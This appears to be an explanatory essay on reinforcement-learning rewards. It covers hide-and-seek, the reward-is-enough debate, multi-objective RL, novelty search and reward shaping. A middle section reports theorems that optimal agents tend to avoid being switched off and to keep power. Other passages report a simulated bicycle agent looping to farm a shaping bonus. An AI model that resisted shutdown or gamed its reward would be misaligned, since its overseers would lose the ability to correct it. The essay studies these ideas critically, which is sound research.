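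The hide-and-seek reward is relative, which helps to explain why new stages kept appearing. A team scores well only by doing better than its opponents, so every improvement on one side lowers the other side's reward and gives it something new to learn. The walker's reward in POET is absolute. A walker that has mastered its terrain loses nothing when another walker improves, so new challenges have to come from the terrain generator rather than from other learners. Even a relative reward stops driving improvement when the game has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

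Competition can also fail long before the agents run out of new strategies to find. Some developers now train language models by self-play, in which a model invents problems and then learns to solve them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study which found that such training normally collapses unless something controls which problems enter the training data and something outside the model keeps the reward accurate. In hide-and-seek, the simulator keeps the reward accurate because it determines whether a seeker can see a hider independently of either team's judgment.

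An agent may also learn a succession of new strategies without gaining much it can use in other tasks. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes that a curriculum should count as open-ended only if the agent discovers components it can reuse across many kinds of task, since harder episodes alone may teach it only brittle tricks. The hide-and-seek agents did only moderately well by this standard. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks, such as remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall or building a shelter around a post. In three of the tasks, they did slightly better than both agents trained from scratch and agents trained on the novelty reward. They did slightly worse than one or the other in the remaining two, including shelter-building, although they had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes.

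### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objects that the reward-is-enough argument is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and achieving goals means collecting reward, then saying that reward maximisation produces intelligence explains nothing. Roitblat compares the argument to the explanation given by a doctor in Molière, that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

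A related complaint is that nothing could count against the hypothesis. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this objection in 1959 to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as the result of past rewards. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to suppose that the person was once rewarded for saying so in the presence of some feature of the painting. He would have to suppose the same if the person said "crooked". Silver and colleagues can likewise find a reward behind any ability after the fact.

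Whether the objection succeeds depends on which claim it targets. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, summarises the hypothesis as the idea that maximising reward may be enough to *understand* intelligence. That is a point of view, and Roitblat seems right that no observation could refute it. But the claim that training on one simple reward will produce memory, tool use or cooperation is not circular, because researchers can measure those abilities without looking at the reward. The hide-and-seek experiment tested this claim for tool use, and tool use appeared. A negative result would have been weak evidence against the claim, however, because a defender could have said that the arena was too simple or the agent too weak, and nobody has specified in advance how rich an environment has to be.

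Roitblat's TechTalks essay also argues that a reward can only select among behaviours that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly like a bat. AlphaZero started with the rules of the game, a method for searching through possible moves and an output limited to moves, so its designers had done much of the work. This is a fair description of AlphaZero, and the hide-and-seek agents also began with the ability to move, grab and lock. But nobody gave them an action for building a shelter. They discovered how to build one by combining simpler actions, and the reward then reinforced the combination. The behaviours that selection can produce therefore depend on how many useful combinations of basic actions the agent's body and world allow.

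Silver and colleagues say that they offer no guarantee about how quickly an agent would learn. This is a large gap, because the first three steps of their argument are about what an agent that earns a lot of reward must be like, and only the fourth is about whether training will produce one. Suppose an agent gets +1 for typing the correct 30-digit code into a lock and nothing for any other code. The agent must know the code to maximise this reward, but the reward doesn't help the agent find it. At a trillion guesses a second, the search would take about 16 billion years on average.

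Simple rewards often produce skills slowly. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, to learn to lock away the ramps. They suggest that learning took this long because the reward was only loosely connected to the skills it eventually produced.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that a quite simple reward function would be enough to produce a superintelligence far more capable than people or today's models, but that it would be misaligned, meaning that its goals would differ from those its designers wanted. In his view, people can do many things that language models can't, such as founding and running an innovative company, but not because they have better reward functions.

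Byrnes's opinion is about what a learning algorithm could do, possibly one that nobody has invented yet, so neither hide-and-seek nor AlphaZero can confirm it. But Byrnes does distinguish capability from safety, which the kitchen robot example conflates. A reward for cleanliness might be enough to make a robot extremely capable but far too simple to make it safe to live with.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

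A mathematical result helps explain why a simple reward might produce a capable agent with unwanted behavior. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions are best for most reward functions.

A robot stands in a hall with two one-way doors. The left door leads to room A, where the robot must stay forever. The right door leads to a corridor, from which it can enter room B or room C and must then stay there. The robot is patient, so only the reward per step in its final room matters. Suppose the three rooms give rewards of 5, 3 and 0 per step, in some order. The right door is best in four of the six possible orders, because room A gives 5 in only two.

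In any assignment where A is the best room, swapping its number with B's makes the right door the better choice. Every assignment that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right. The assignments in which C is best also favour the right door, so more assignments favour the right than the left. The same argument works for any three different numbers. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for patient agents. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another set, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

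If room A stands for being switched off, and the right door leads to 99 other final states instead of two, shutdown is best in only one hundredth of the assignments. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where a ghost can end the game at once, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Avoiding the ghost is best for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's usual score.

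They also define the power of a state, as the average over many reward functions of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest return any policy could get starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step. If every room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, room A has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. For a very patient robot, the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three. Going right keeps more power than going left.

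With a discount factor close to 0, the robot considers little beyond the next reward, so it compares the reward in room A with the reward in the corridor. Either is equally likely to be higher, so half of the reward functions favour the right door. As the discount factor rises towards 1, that share rises to two thirds.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe its state fully, and that its policy is optimal, which trained policies in complicated environments rarely are. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases, but they didn't prove it. When they say "most" reward functions, they also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Engineers don't choose reward functions at random, and they might deliberately pick one of the few that make shutdown the best outcome. The theorem also doesn't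 imply that an agent with more options will take options away from people.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule optimises nothing, but five of its six settings lead to B. If B is the larger set of outcomes, most settings of such a procedure will lead to it. The result does not apply to a rule that chooses A at every setting.

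Turner now thinks the first paper was wrong to treat a reward function as if it specified the trained agent's goal. In training, a reward mainly determines how strongly each experience changes the network, and the resulting agent may pursue some other goal, or none in particular. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching room B may have learned only to follow a blue line on the floor. Turner still considers the theorems informative about agents that plan and compare outcomes by some standard of their own, but no longer about optimal policies for a training reward.

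*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that even for agents that do plan, the usefulness of power doesn't determine how far they will go to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity has to show that they would lack such restraints, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Thorstad's reply works better for a language model, which may have picked up many of these competing concerns from the large amount of human writing it learned from, than for an agent whose only standard is the number of pebbles. That agent would have no such concerns.

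The pebble example and the theorem share the premise that the structure of the world makes some things useful for a wide range of rewards. Silver and colleagues use it to argue that an agent with almost any reward would benefit from knowledge, planning and the help of other people, and Turner and colleagues use it to argue that such an agent would also benefit from staying in operation and keeping its choices open. Anyone who expects a pebble reward to produce an agent that can run a company should therefore expect that agent to have a reason to avoid being switched off. Critics who dismiss the theorem because real agents are not optimal have to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the claim that a simple reward can produce broad ability.

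Neither argument implies that the agent will keep developing. The robot in the hall goes right to keep its options open, but those options are useful only until it can choose between the two rooms. It then enters the better one and stays there. Similarly, the pebble collector has a reason to acquire new abilities only while better ways to collect pebbles remain for it to master.

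## One reward signal or several

The pebble collector has only one thing to count, so a single number per step is enough to describe its task. A driverless taxi should be safe, quick and economical, and to combine those aims into one number, its designer has to decide how many minutes of travel time a scraped bumper is worth. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Silver and colleagues' argument that reward is enough concerns what an agent will learn by pursuing a reward, but it would apply much less widely if many goals could not be expressed this way.

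### When a single number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals fit the hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, and between gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

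- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
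- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee that every history has a score and that the better gamble is the one with the higher average score. A designer could reward each step with the change it makes to the score, but that reward might depend on everything that had happened before.

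The fifth axiom removes that dependence. If u is the worth of a history, t its first experience and h the rest, then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount factor can vary from one experience to another.

### A task that no such reward can express

Some very simple tasks break the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. It proves that no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, if the state is just the agent's position and any of the four directions will do. Another task that no Markov reward can express has two states and requires the agent to take a different action in each.

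Suppose a robot shuttles between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue one. The designer wants it to press red in one room and blue in the other, but doesn't mind which room is which. Pressing red or blue earns R₁ or B₁ in the first room, and R₂ or B₂ in the second. On each round trip, the two acceptable policies earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂, while the two unacceptable ones earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. Both pairs of policies have the same total reward, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both of the unacceptable ones.

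The task breaks the fifth axiom because an earlier experience reverses a preference. Blue is the better button after red and the worse one after blue. The designer can fix this by making the reward depend on the last colour pressed, with +1 for each change of colour. The reward is still one number per step, so the problem was that the original reward depended on too little information.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. People don't choose their goals at random, so these proportions are weak evidence about real tasks. The same paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task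 in a finite environment or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds necessary and sufficient conditions for several kinds of task.

Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who moves an agent to a new environment may therefore have to change the reward even though the task is the same.

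### The case for vector rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that an agent should receive a vector reward, a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. This approach is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, including imitation, but they object to combining objectives in a weighted sum because some good compromises then never score highest, whatever the weights.

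Suppose a household robot can cook ten meals and clean no rooms in a day, clean ten rooms and cook no meals, or do four of each. If its reward is a weighted sum, with weight w on meals and 1 − w on rooms, these routines score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the extreme routines always scores at least 5, and the balanced routine is never the best. If the reward is instead the number of meals multiplied by the number of rooms, the scores are 0, 0 and 16, and the balanced routine is best.

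But a robot that alternates between the first two routines averages (5,5), more of both than (4,4). If the family can freeze meals and leave the dirt for a day, the averages matter, so the robot should alternate. If the family needs dinner and a clean kitchen every day, alternating scores zero every day and (4,4) is still best.

The family that judges each day separately can express its goal as a single number at each step. The reward is the increase in the product of meals cooked and rooms cleaned that day. If a robot has cooked four meals and cleaned three rooms, cleaning a fourth room earns it 4 points, because the product rises from 12 to 16. This reward depends on the day's totals so far and isn't a weighted sum.

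The family that multiplies the averages can't do this, because its preferences break the independence axiom. It ranks (4,4) above (10,0), since their products are 16 and 0. But if each is mixed with an equal chance of (0,10), the averages become (2,7) and (5,5), the products become 14 and 25, and the ranking reverses.

A limit on an average causes the same trouble. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible with at most one scrape a week on average. It prefers a driving style that averages 50 trips and one scrape a week to one that averages 100 trips and two scrapes, because the second style breaks the limit. If a coin flip keeps the taxi in the garage half the time, the averages fall to 25 trips and half a scrape for the first style, and 50 trips and one scrape for the second. Both styles now meet the limit, so the firm prefers the second. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract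 example of the same reversal.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as avoiding collisions above all and using speed only to break ties. These break the continuity axiom, since no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny added risk of collision. Few people would want a taxi to work this way, because every trip carries some risk of collision and the taxi would therefore stay parked.

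With a vector reward, somebody still has to supply a rule for comparing lists of numbers to determine what the agent should do. If that rule obeys the first four axioms, a single number can represent it. The stronger argument for vectors is that they can help the agent learn, because adding the numbers together discards information it might need later.

### Different signals for different parts of an agent

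Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, gives another reason to use several signals, one that applies even to an animal trying to do one thing well. His example is a songbird whose brain already has a circuit for judging how good a song sounds. To improve its singing, the bird needs a higher reward when the song sounds better. But it must also decide whether to practise or look for food, and a bad singer needs practice most. For that decision, practising should be more rewarding when the song sounds worse, and a single signal can't follow both rules.

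Byrnes considers several ways to keep a single signal. Rewarding the rate of improvement would discourage a bird that improves slowly, even though it may need to keep practising for a long time. Rewarding the wish to sing well would require the bird to have that concept and its genes to identify it. The solution is to send the first signal to the circuits that control the notes and the second to the circuits that decide how to spend time, which Byrnes thinks is what evolution did.

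In principle, a single reward for singing well as an adult could make practice worthwhile, because an accurate value function would include the later benefit. But a bird grows up only once, so it can't learn the value of early practice by trial and error. Byrnes's argument is therefore about what an agent can learn from a reward in one lifetime, and it doesn't contradict Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

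Perception is a similar case. If every unpleasant event retrained the whole brain to make such events less likely, a camper frightened by a spider might learn to keep their eyes shut or stop recognising spiders. Byrnes concludes that perception needs a training signal for accuracy, separate from reward.

Experiments support the idea that birds use separate reward signals. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises by himself, so, as *Correctness is its own reward* explains, he must judge his own singing. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg, 2018) compared how such birds learn notes and places. When landing on one of two perches set off a strobe light, the birds made 81% of their landings on the other perch. When it set off short bursts of noise, they preferred the noisy perch. But when the same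 noise followed low-pitched versions of a particular syllable, all five birds avoided it by raising the syllable's pitch, by an average of 8.8 Hz a day. The strobe light had no detectable effect on pitch.

The same noise therefore made the birds less likely to sing a note but more likely to choose a perch, and they preferred the noisy perch even while singing. Murdoch and colleagues report that, in earlier recordings, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in one midbrain region had connections to the song system, and those were the ones that signalled errors in the song. These findings do not test Byrnes's second rule, because the researchers did not measure whether singing badly makes practice more rewarding.

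Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared combined and separate reward signals in an artificial agent that moved around a grid with four resources and had to keep its internal level of each near 5. In one version, a single network learned from a reward that combined all four needs. In the other, four smaller networks each learned from one need, and the agent took the action with the highest total of their value estimates. The single network did better when it first spent a long time acting at random. The four networks needed almost no random actions, perhaps because meeting one need took the agent to places that were informative about the others.

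Halfway through, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20. The agent with four networks kept the other levels steady, while the agent with one network let them drift and didn't clearly recover. The formula for the combined reward may explain part of this difference. Overall need was calculated as the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four deviations. With one level stuck 15 units too high, correcting another that was 1 unit off would earn about 0.002 points, while a separate learner would earn 1 point for the same correction. Adding the four separate rewards would have avoided this, so the recovery test doesn't isolate the benefit of having several learners.

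### Adapting to new priorities

Separate rewards can save an agent from relearning when its priorities change. Suppose a taxi's fast route earns 10 points for speed and loses 6 for energy, while its slow route earns 5 and loses 2. The totals are 4 and 3, so the fast route is better. If energy becomes twice as important, the totals become −2 and 1, and the slow route is better. The taxi can calculate the new totals immediately if it recorded speed and energy separately, but it has to drive both routes again if it recorded only the original totals.

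Vamplew and colleagues recommend that agents act on their current priorities while also learning what would be best under other priorities. This can work well, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy that takes the priorities as an extra input, such as 70% speed and 30% energy saving. It learned from recordings of six simulated robot tasks, with part of the range of priorities left out.

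Without further training, the policy did better on the missing priorities in all six tasks than a network trained from scratch on examples of them. The comparison used hypervolume, which rises as a set of solutions covers better trade-offs. The policy's hypervolume ranged from about 1% higher for a two-legged walker to more than double for a one-legged hopper. On the walker, it also followed the requested priorities much more closely, scoring 0.99 against the new network's 0.17. The result shows that the policy had a head start, but the new network had only 1,000 training updates and might have caught up with more.

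Yang and colleagues also trained a policy on five of the tasks and adapted it to the sixth, where it again beat a network trained from scratch. They say they can't yet tell how much of this gain came from learning about trade-offs and how much from seeing more robot movement of any kind.

Several signals therefore help an agent adapt to new priorities, provided it has already recorded the things those priorities concern. A taxi that never recorded noise gets no help when its passengers ask for quiet. Adapting in this way is also different from gaining new abilities. Yang and colleagues note that the quality of the recordings limits the hypervolume their policy can reach, so the policy mostly gained better coverage of the compromises between known behaviours.

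A policy designed to handle any trade-off between rewards may train on only a few. Some training methods relabel each attempt with the trade-off the agent achieved instead of the one requested. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Its attempts all produce much the same trade-off, so after relabelling, the policy trains on a narrow cluster of trade-offs instead of the wide range requested.

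How much of what an agent learns for one priority carries over to another also depends on how different the best behaviours for each are. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) measures the conflict between priorities by how little their good policies overlap in the situations they visit. Learning for all priorities takes little more experience than learning for one when the overlap is large, but when there is almost none, what the agent learns for one priority is of little use for another.

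### What conflicts between signals cost

When one network learns from several rewards, an update that helps with one can undo progress on another. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) measured this in a robot that had to balance while navigating. The two objectives pulled the network's weights in opposing directions in 28% to 32% of updates. When the robot's pitch (its tilt) was low, the average update for balance was 36 times as large as the one for navigation, but at higher pitch the two were nearly equal. A weighting of the two rewards that suits one posture may therefore be badly wrong for another.

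Adding rewards together too early can also hide differences that matter. Suppose a language model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format. GRPO, a common training algorithm, adds up each answer's points and then rescales the totals within the group of answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that the higher-scoring answer then gets the same training signal, 0.71, whether it leads by two points or one. They rescale each reward separately before adding, which raises the signal for a two-point lead to 1.41. In mathematical training that rewarded both accuracy and brevity, this change improved one model's accuracy on competition problems by up to 6.3%.

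Liu and colleagues also found that a model often optimizes mainly for the easier reward, even when the harder one has a larger weight. Giving the easier reward only after the model had reached a threshold on the harder one worked better than increasing the harder reward's weight.

Overlapping rewards cause a different problem, because a weighted sum counts whatever they share more than once. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026) tried to correct for this in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, but their correction can make a reward's effective weight negative. With two nearly identical rewards for mathematics, training drove down the one with the smaller weight. With three or four rewards, the method raised the rewards earned in training but not accuracy on new problems.

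*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that some language models got worse on one objective while improving on another, even though the updates for the different objectives rarely opposed each other. Checking for opposing updates is therefore not enough to detect such declines.

Some conflict between objectives is unavoidable once an agent becomes good at its task. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that conflict rose sharply when agents reached the best available trade-offs. In complex tasks, including control of a simulated humanoid, pairs of objectives then often conflicted in 30% to 55% of training steps. For example, a humanoid that can't yet stand improves both its speed and its energy use by learning to stand. Once it moves as well as its body allows, it can go faster only by using more energy.

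## When improving the score leads away from new abilities

An agent with a single objective has no conflicting rewards, but the changes that raise its score now may not lead to the highest score later. A two-legged robot rewarded for distance at first scores higher by throwing itself forwards than by swinging its legs and falling over on the spot, although it will have to swing its legs to walk. An objective is deceptive if its immediate improvements lead away from its best solutions. Lehman and Stanley, in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, they have to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards.

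### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot using six sensors that detect nearby walls and four that show the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT designs the network. It scores a population of networks, makes slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring ones, and repeats. NEAT starts with very simple networks and gradually adds units and connections.

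In the ordinary version of the experiment, the score, or fitness, was

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when its time runs out, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

Suppose b is 100 and a dead end stops the robot 10 units from the goal, with a wall in between, so the robot scores 90. The open route first leads away from the goal, so an altered copy that backs out of the dead end and gets partway along that route might finish 50 units away and score 50. Evolution then favours the robot in the dead end, and the population loses the copy that had begun to find the way round. A network that takes the open route scores above 90 only if it follows nearly all of it, and a single random alteration is very unlikely to produce such a network.

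Novelty search replaces fitness with a measure of how much a robot's behaviour differs from what other robots have done. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by the place where it finished. The novelty of a finishing place x is its average distance from the k nearest finishing places on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest places and dist is the squared distance. If k is 2 and the nearest places are 1 and 3 units away, the novelty is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The record covers the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel enough when they appeared. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end scores almost nothing, while one that stops in an empty stretch of corridor scores highly, and evolution builds on it. The score does not depend on the location of the goal, which the algorithm uses only to check whether the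 search can stop.

On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, while fitness-based search found one in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so selecting for fitness was no better than random selection. On the easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based search always succeeded, but fitness-based search took about three times as many trials (56,334 on average, against 18,274). The gap persists in harsher mazes. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), fitness-based search failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent generations, succeeded in 67.

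Lehman and Stanley also gave a two-legged robot 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best robots averaged 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres when evolution selected for distance. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait. Rewarding novelty can lead to walking because, once the easy ways of falling over are no longer new, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

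Lehman and Stanley blame the objective for these failures, because the same algorithm with the same settings succeeded once they changed the score, but the learner seems partly responsible too. The fitness function ranks the outcomes correctly, since no finishing place scores higher than the goal. A learner that could estimate where each partial route leads would take the long way round under the same reward, just as the robot in the two-corridor example goes right when it has an accurate value function. The search fails because it treats a robot's current score as an estimate of what its descendants could achieve. Whether an objective is deceptive therefore depends on the learner as well as the reward. Lehman and Stanley's working definition allows for this, since under it a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm would not solve it in a reasonable time.

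### Do ambitious objectives defeat themselves?

Lehman and Stanley argue more generally in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that searching for any fixed objective may limit what a search can achieve. In their view, the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide the search, because the goal takes many steps to reach and the early ones usually don't resemble it. This fits POET's walkers, which mastered some hard terrains only after training on others that seemed unlikely to help.

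The maze results are weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the mazes are deceptive by design. In a maze without dead ends, fitness would rise steadily on the way to the goal, and there would be no reason to ignore the goal. AlphaZero is a possible counterexample, since it reached superhuman strength at Go while being rewarded only for winning. But it played against itself, so even a weak early version could win about half its games and learn from them. A beginner rewarded only for beating a world champion would have learned nothing. An ambitious objective can therefore work if something else provides the intermediate steps.

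Novelty search has limits too. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search in 2. Removing the walls had made the space of possible behaviours too large, and most of it was irrelevant. A robot could keep finishing somewhere new by wandering across the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

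Novelty search also requires someone to choose how to describe behaviour. Surprisingly, recording the robot's position 200 times per trial, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, made no significant difference. Very coarse descriptions also worked, even one that recorded only which quarter of the maze the robot finished in. But when Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by fitness alone, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That description treats all places at the same distance from the goal as identical, so a robot partway along the open route can look the same as one in a dead end. The description has to distinguish the intermediate steps that matter. It is easy to guess that location matters in a maze, but much harder to know what to record for a mathematical proof or a business plan.

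Novelty search doesn't refine what it finds, and it can continue forever without producing anything of interest. Lehman and Stanley point out that the maze search could keep evolving robots that stop in slightly different places. They suggest using novelty to find rough solutions and an ordinary objective to improve them, and they deny that novelty search is simply better.

### Sparse rewards and the bicycle that rode in circles

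A designer who wants to avoid a deceptive reward can reward only the final result. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe a household robot that has to find a coffee machine. If it gets a reward only on arrival, the reward is sparse, meaning the robot may need a long sequence of correct actions before it receives any. If it gets a reward for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine, it can learn from every step, but it may drive into a dead end, knock over furniture or go through a wall.

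Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported a well-known failure of it. They trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a bonus for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. If, for example, every metre towards the goal earns 1 point and every metre away loses none, a loop that goes 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points every lap.

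Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for example a higher number for places closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the bonuses add the following amount to its return:

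[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Here +γΦ(s₁) cancels −γΦ(s₁), +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) after n steps. If the potentials are bounded and γ is less than 1, the γⁿ term shrinks to zero as n grows. In a task that ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the bonuses change the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policies stay the same.

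In the bicycle example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the loop has just two states, a far one with potential 0 and a near one with potential 10. Riding to the near state earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points. Riding back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth −9 after one step of discounting, so the loop earns nothing overall. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy score highest.

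The choice of potential still affects how easily the agent learns. In the two-corridor example, where going left earns 5 points at once and going right is worth 8.1, suppose the potentials are the correct values, which are 8.1 at the junction, 9 and then 10 along the right corridor, and 0 at the end of either corridor. The first step to the left now earns 5 + 0 − 8.1 = −3.1, and the first step to the right earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. After one step into each corridor, a robot can already tell that right is better by 3.1 points, the same as the difference between the two original returns.

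But a designer who knew the correct values would hardly need to train the robot. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. A potential is in effect a first guess at the value function, and the guess can be bad. If the coffee robot's potential is based on straight-line distance, the robot still gets a bonus for entering the dead end and a penalty for backing out. The theorem guarantees that going round is still the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will find that policy.

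Most successful robot learning has used simpler bonuses without this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. Designers usually find these bonuses by trial and error, adjusting the reward until the robot learns well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues showed experimentally that a reward function can overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings, so a reward tuned for one algorithm may not be the best choice for another. Such overfitting can mislead researchers who compare algorithms under a single hand-tuned reward, because the reward favours the algorithm it was tuned for. Booth and colleagues also found signs of overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards. The experts tended to judge each action in isolation, although the agent maximises the total reward.

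### Keeping stepping stones while using a score

Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that uses both novelty and the score. The user chooses a few features that describe a solution and divides their possible values into a grid. For a walking robot, the features might be its height and weight. The algorithm keeps the best solution it has found for each cell of the grid. It repeatedly picks a stored solution, alters it, and works out which cell the result belongs in. It stores the result if that cell is empty or if the result scores higher than the solution already there.

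A tall, heavy robot that walks badly therefore competes only with other tall, heavy robots, and it stays available as a starting point even if every small robot walks better. In the maze, with one cell per patch of floor, a robot partway along the open route would keep its cell however well the robots in the dead end scored. *GAE* (2026) measures progress by adding up the scores in all the filled cells. If scores are non-negative, this total never falls, because only a better solution can replace an existing one. Mouret and Clune report from preliminary experiments that MAP-Elites also tends to find a higher-scoring best solution than methods that search only for the best one.

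Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues developed, applies a similar idea to exploration in reinforcement learning. It addresses two problems. An agent may forget how to reach a promising place after spending time elsewhere. It may also know the way but fail to get there, because it explores by occasionally acting at random, and one wrong action can ruin a difficult route. If 5% of its actions are random, it has only a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-action route without a random action.

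Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of places and the best route it has found to each. It picks a place, returns there without exploring on the way, and then tries random actions. If it finds a higher-scoring or shorter route to a known place, it replaces the old route. In Atari games, screens that look alike when shrunk heavily count as the same place, and it returns to a place by loading a saved copy of the game. Afterwards, it trains a policy to follow the best routes even when the game randomly disturbs its actions.

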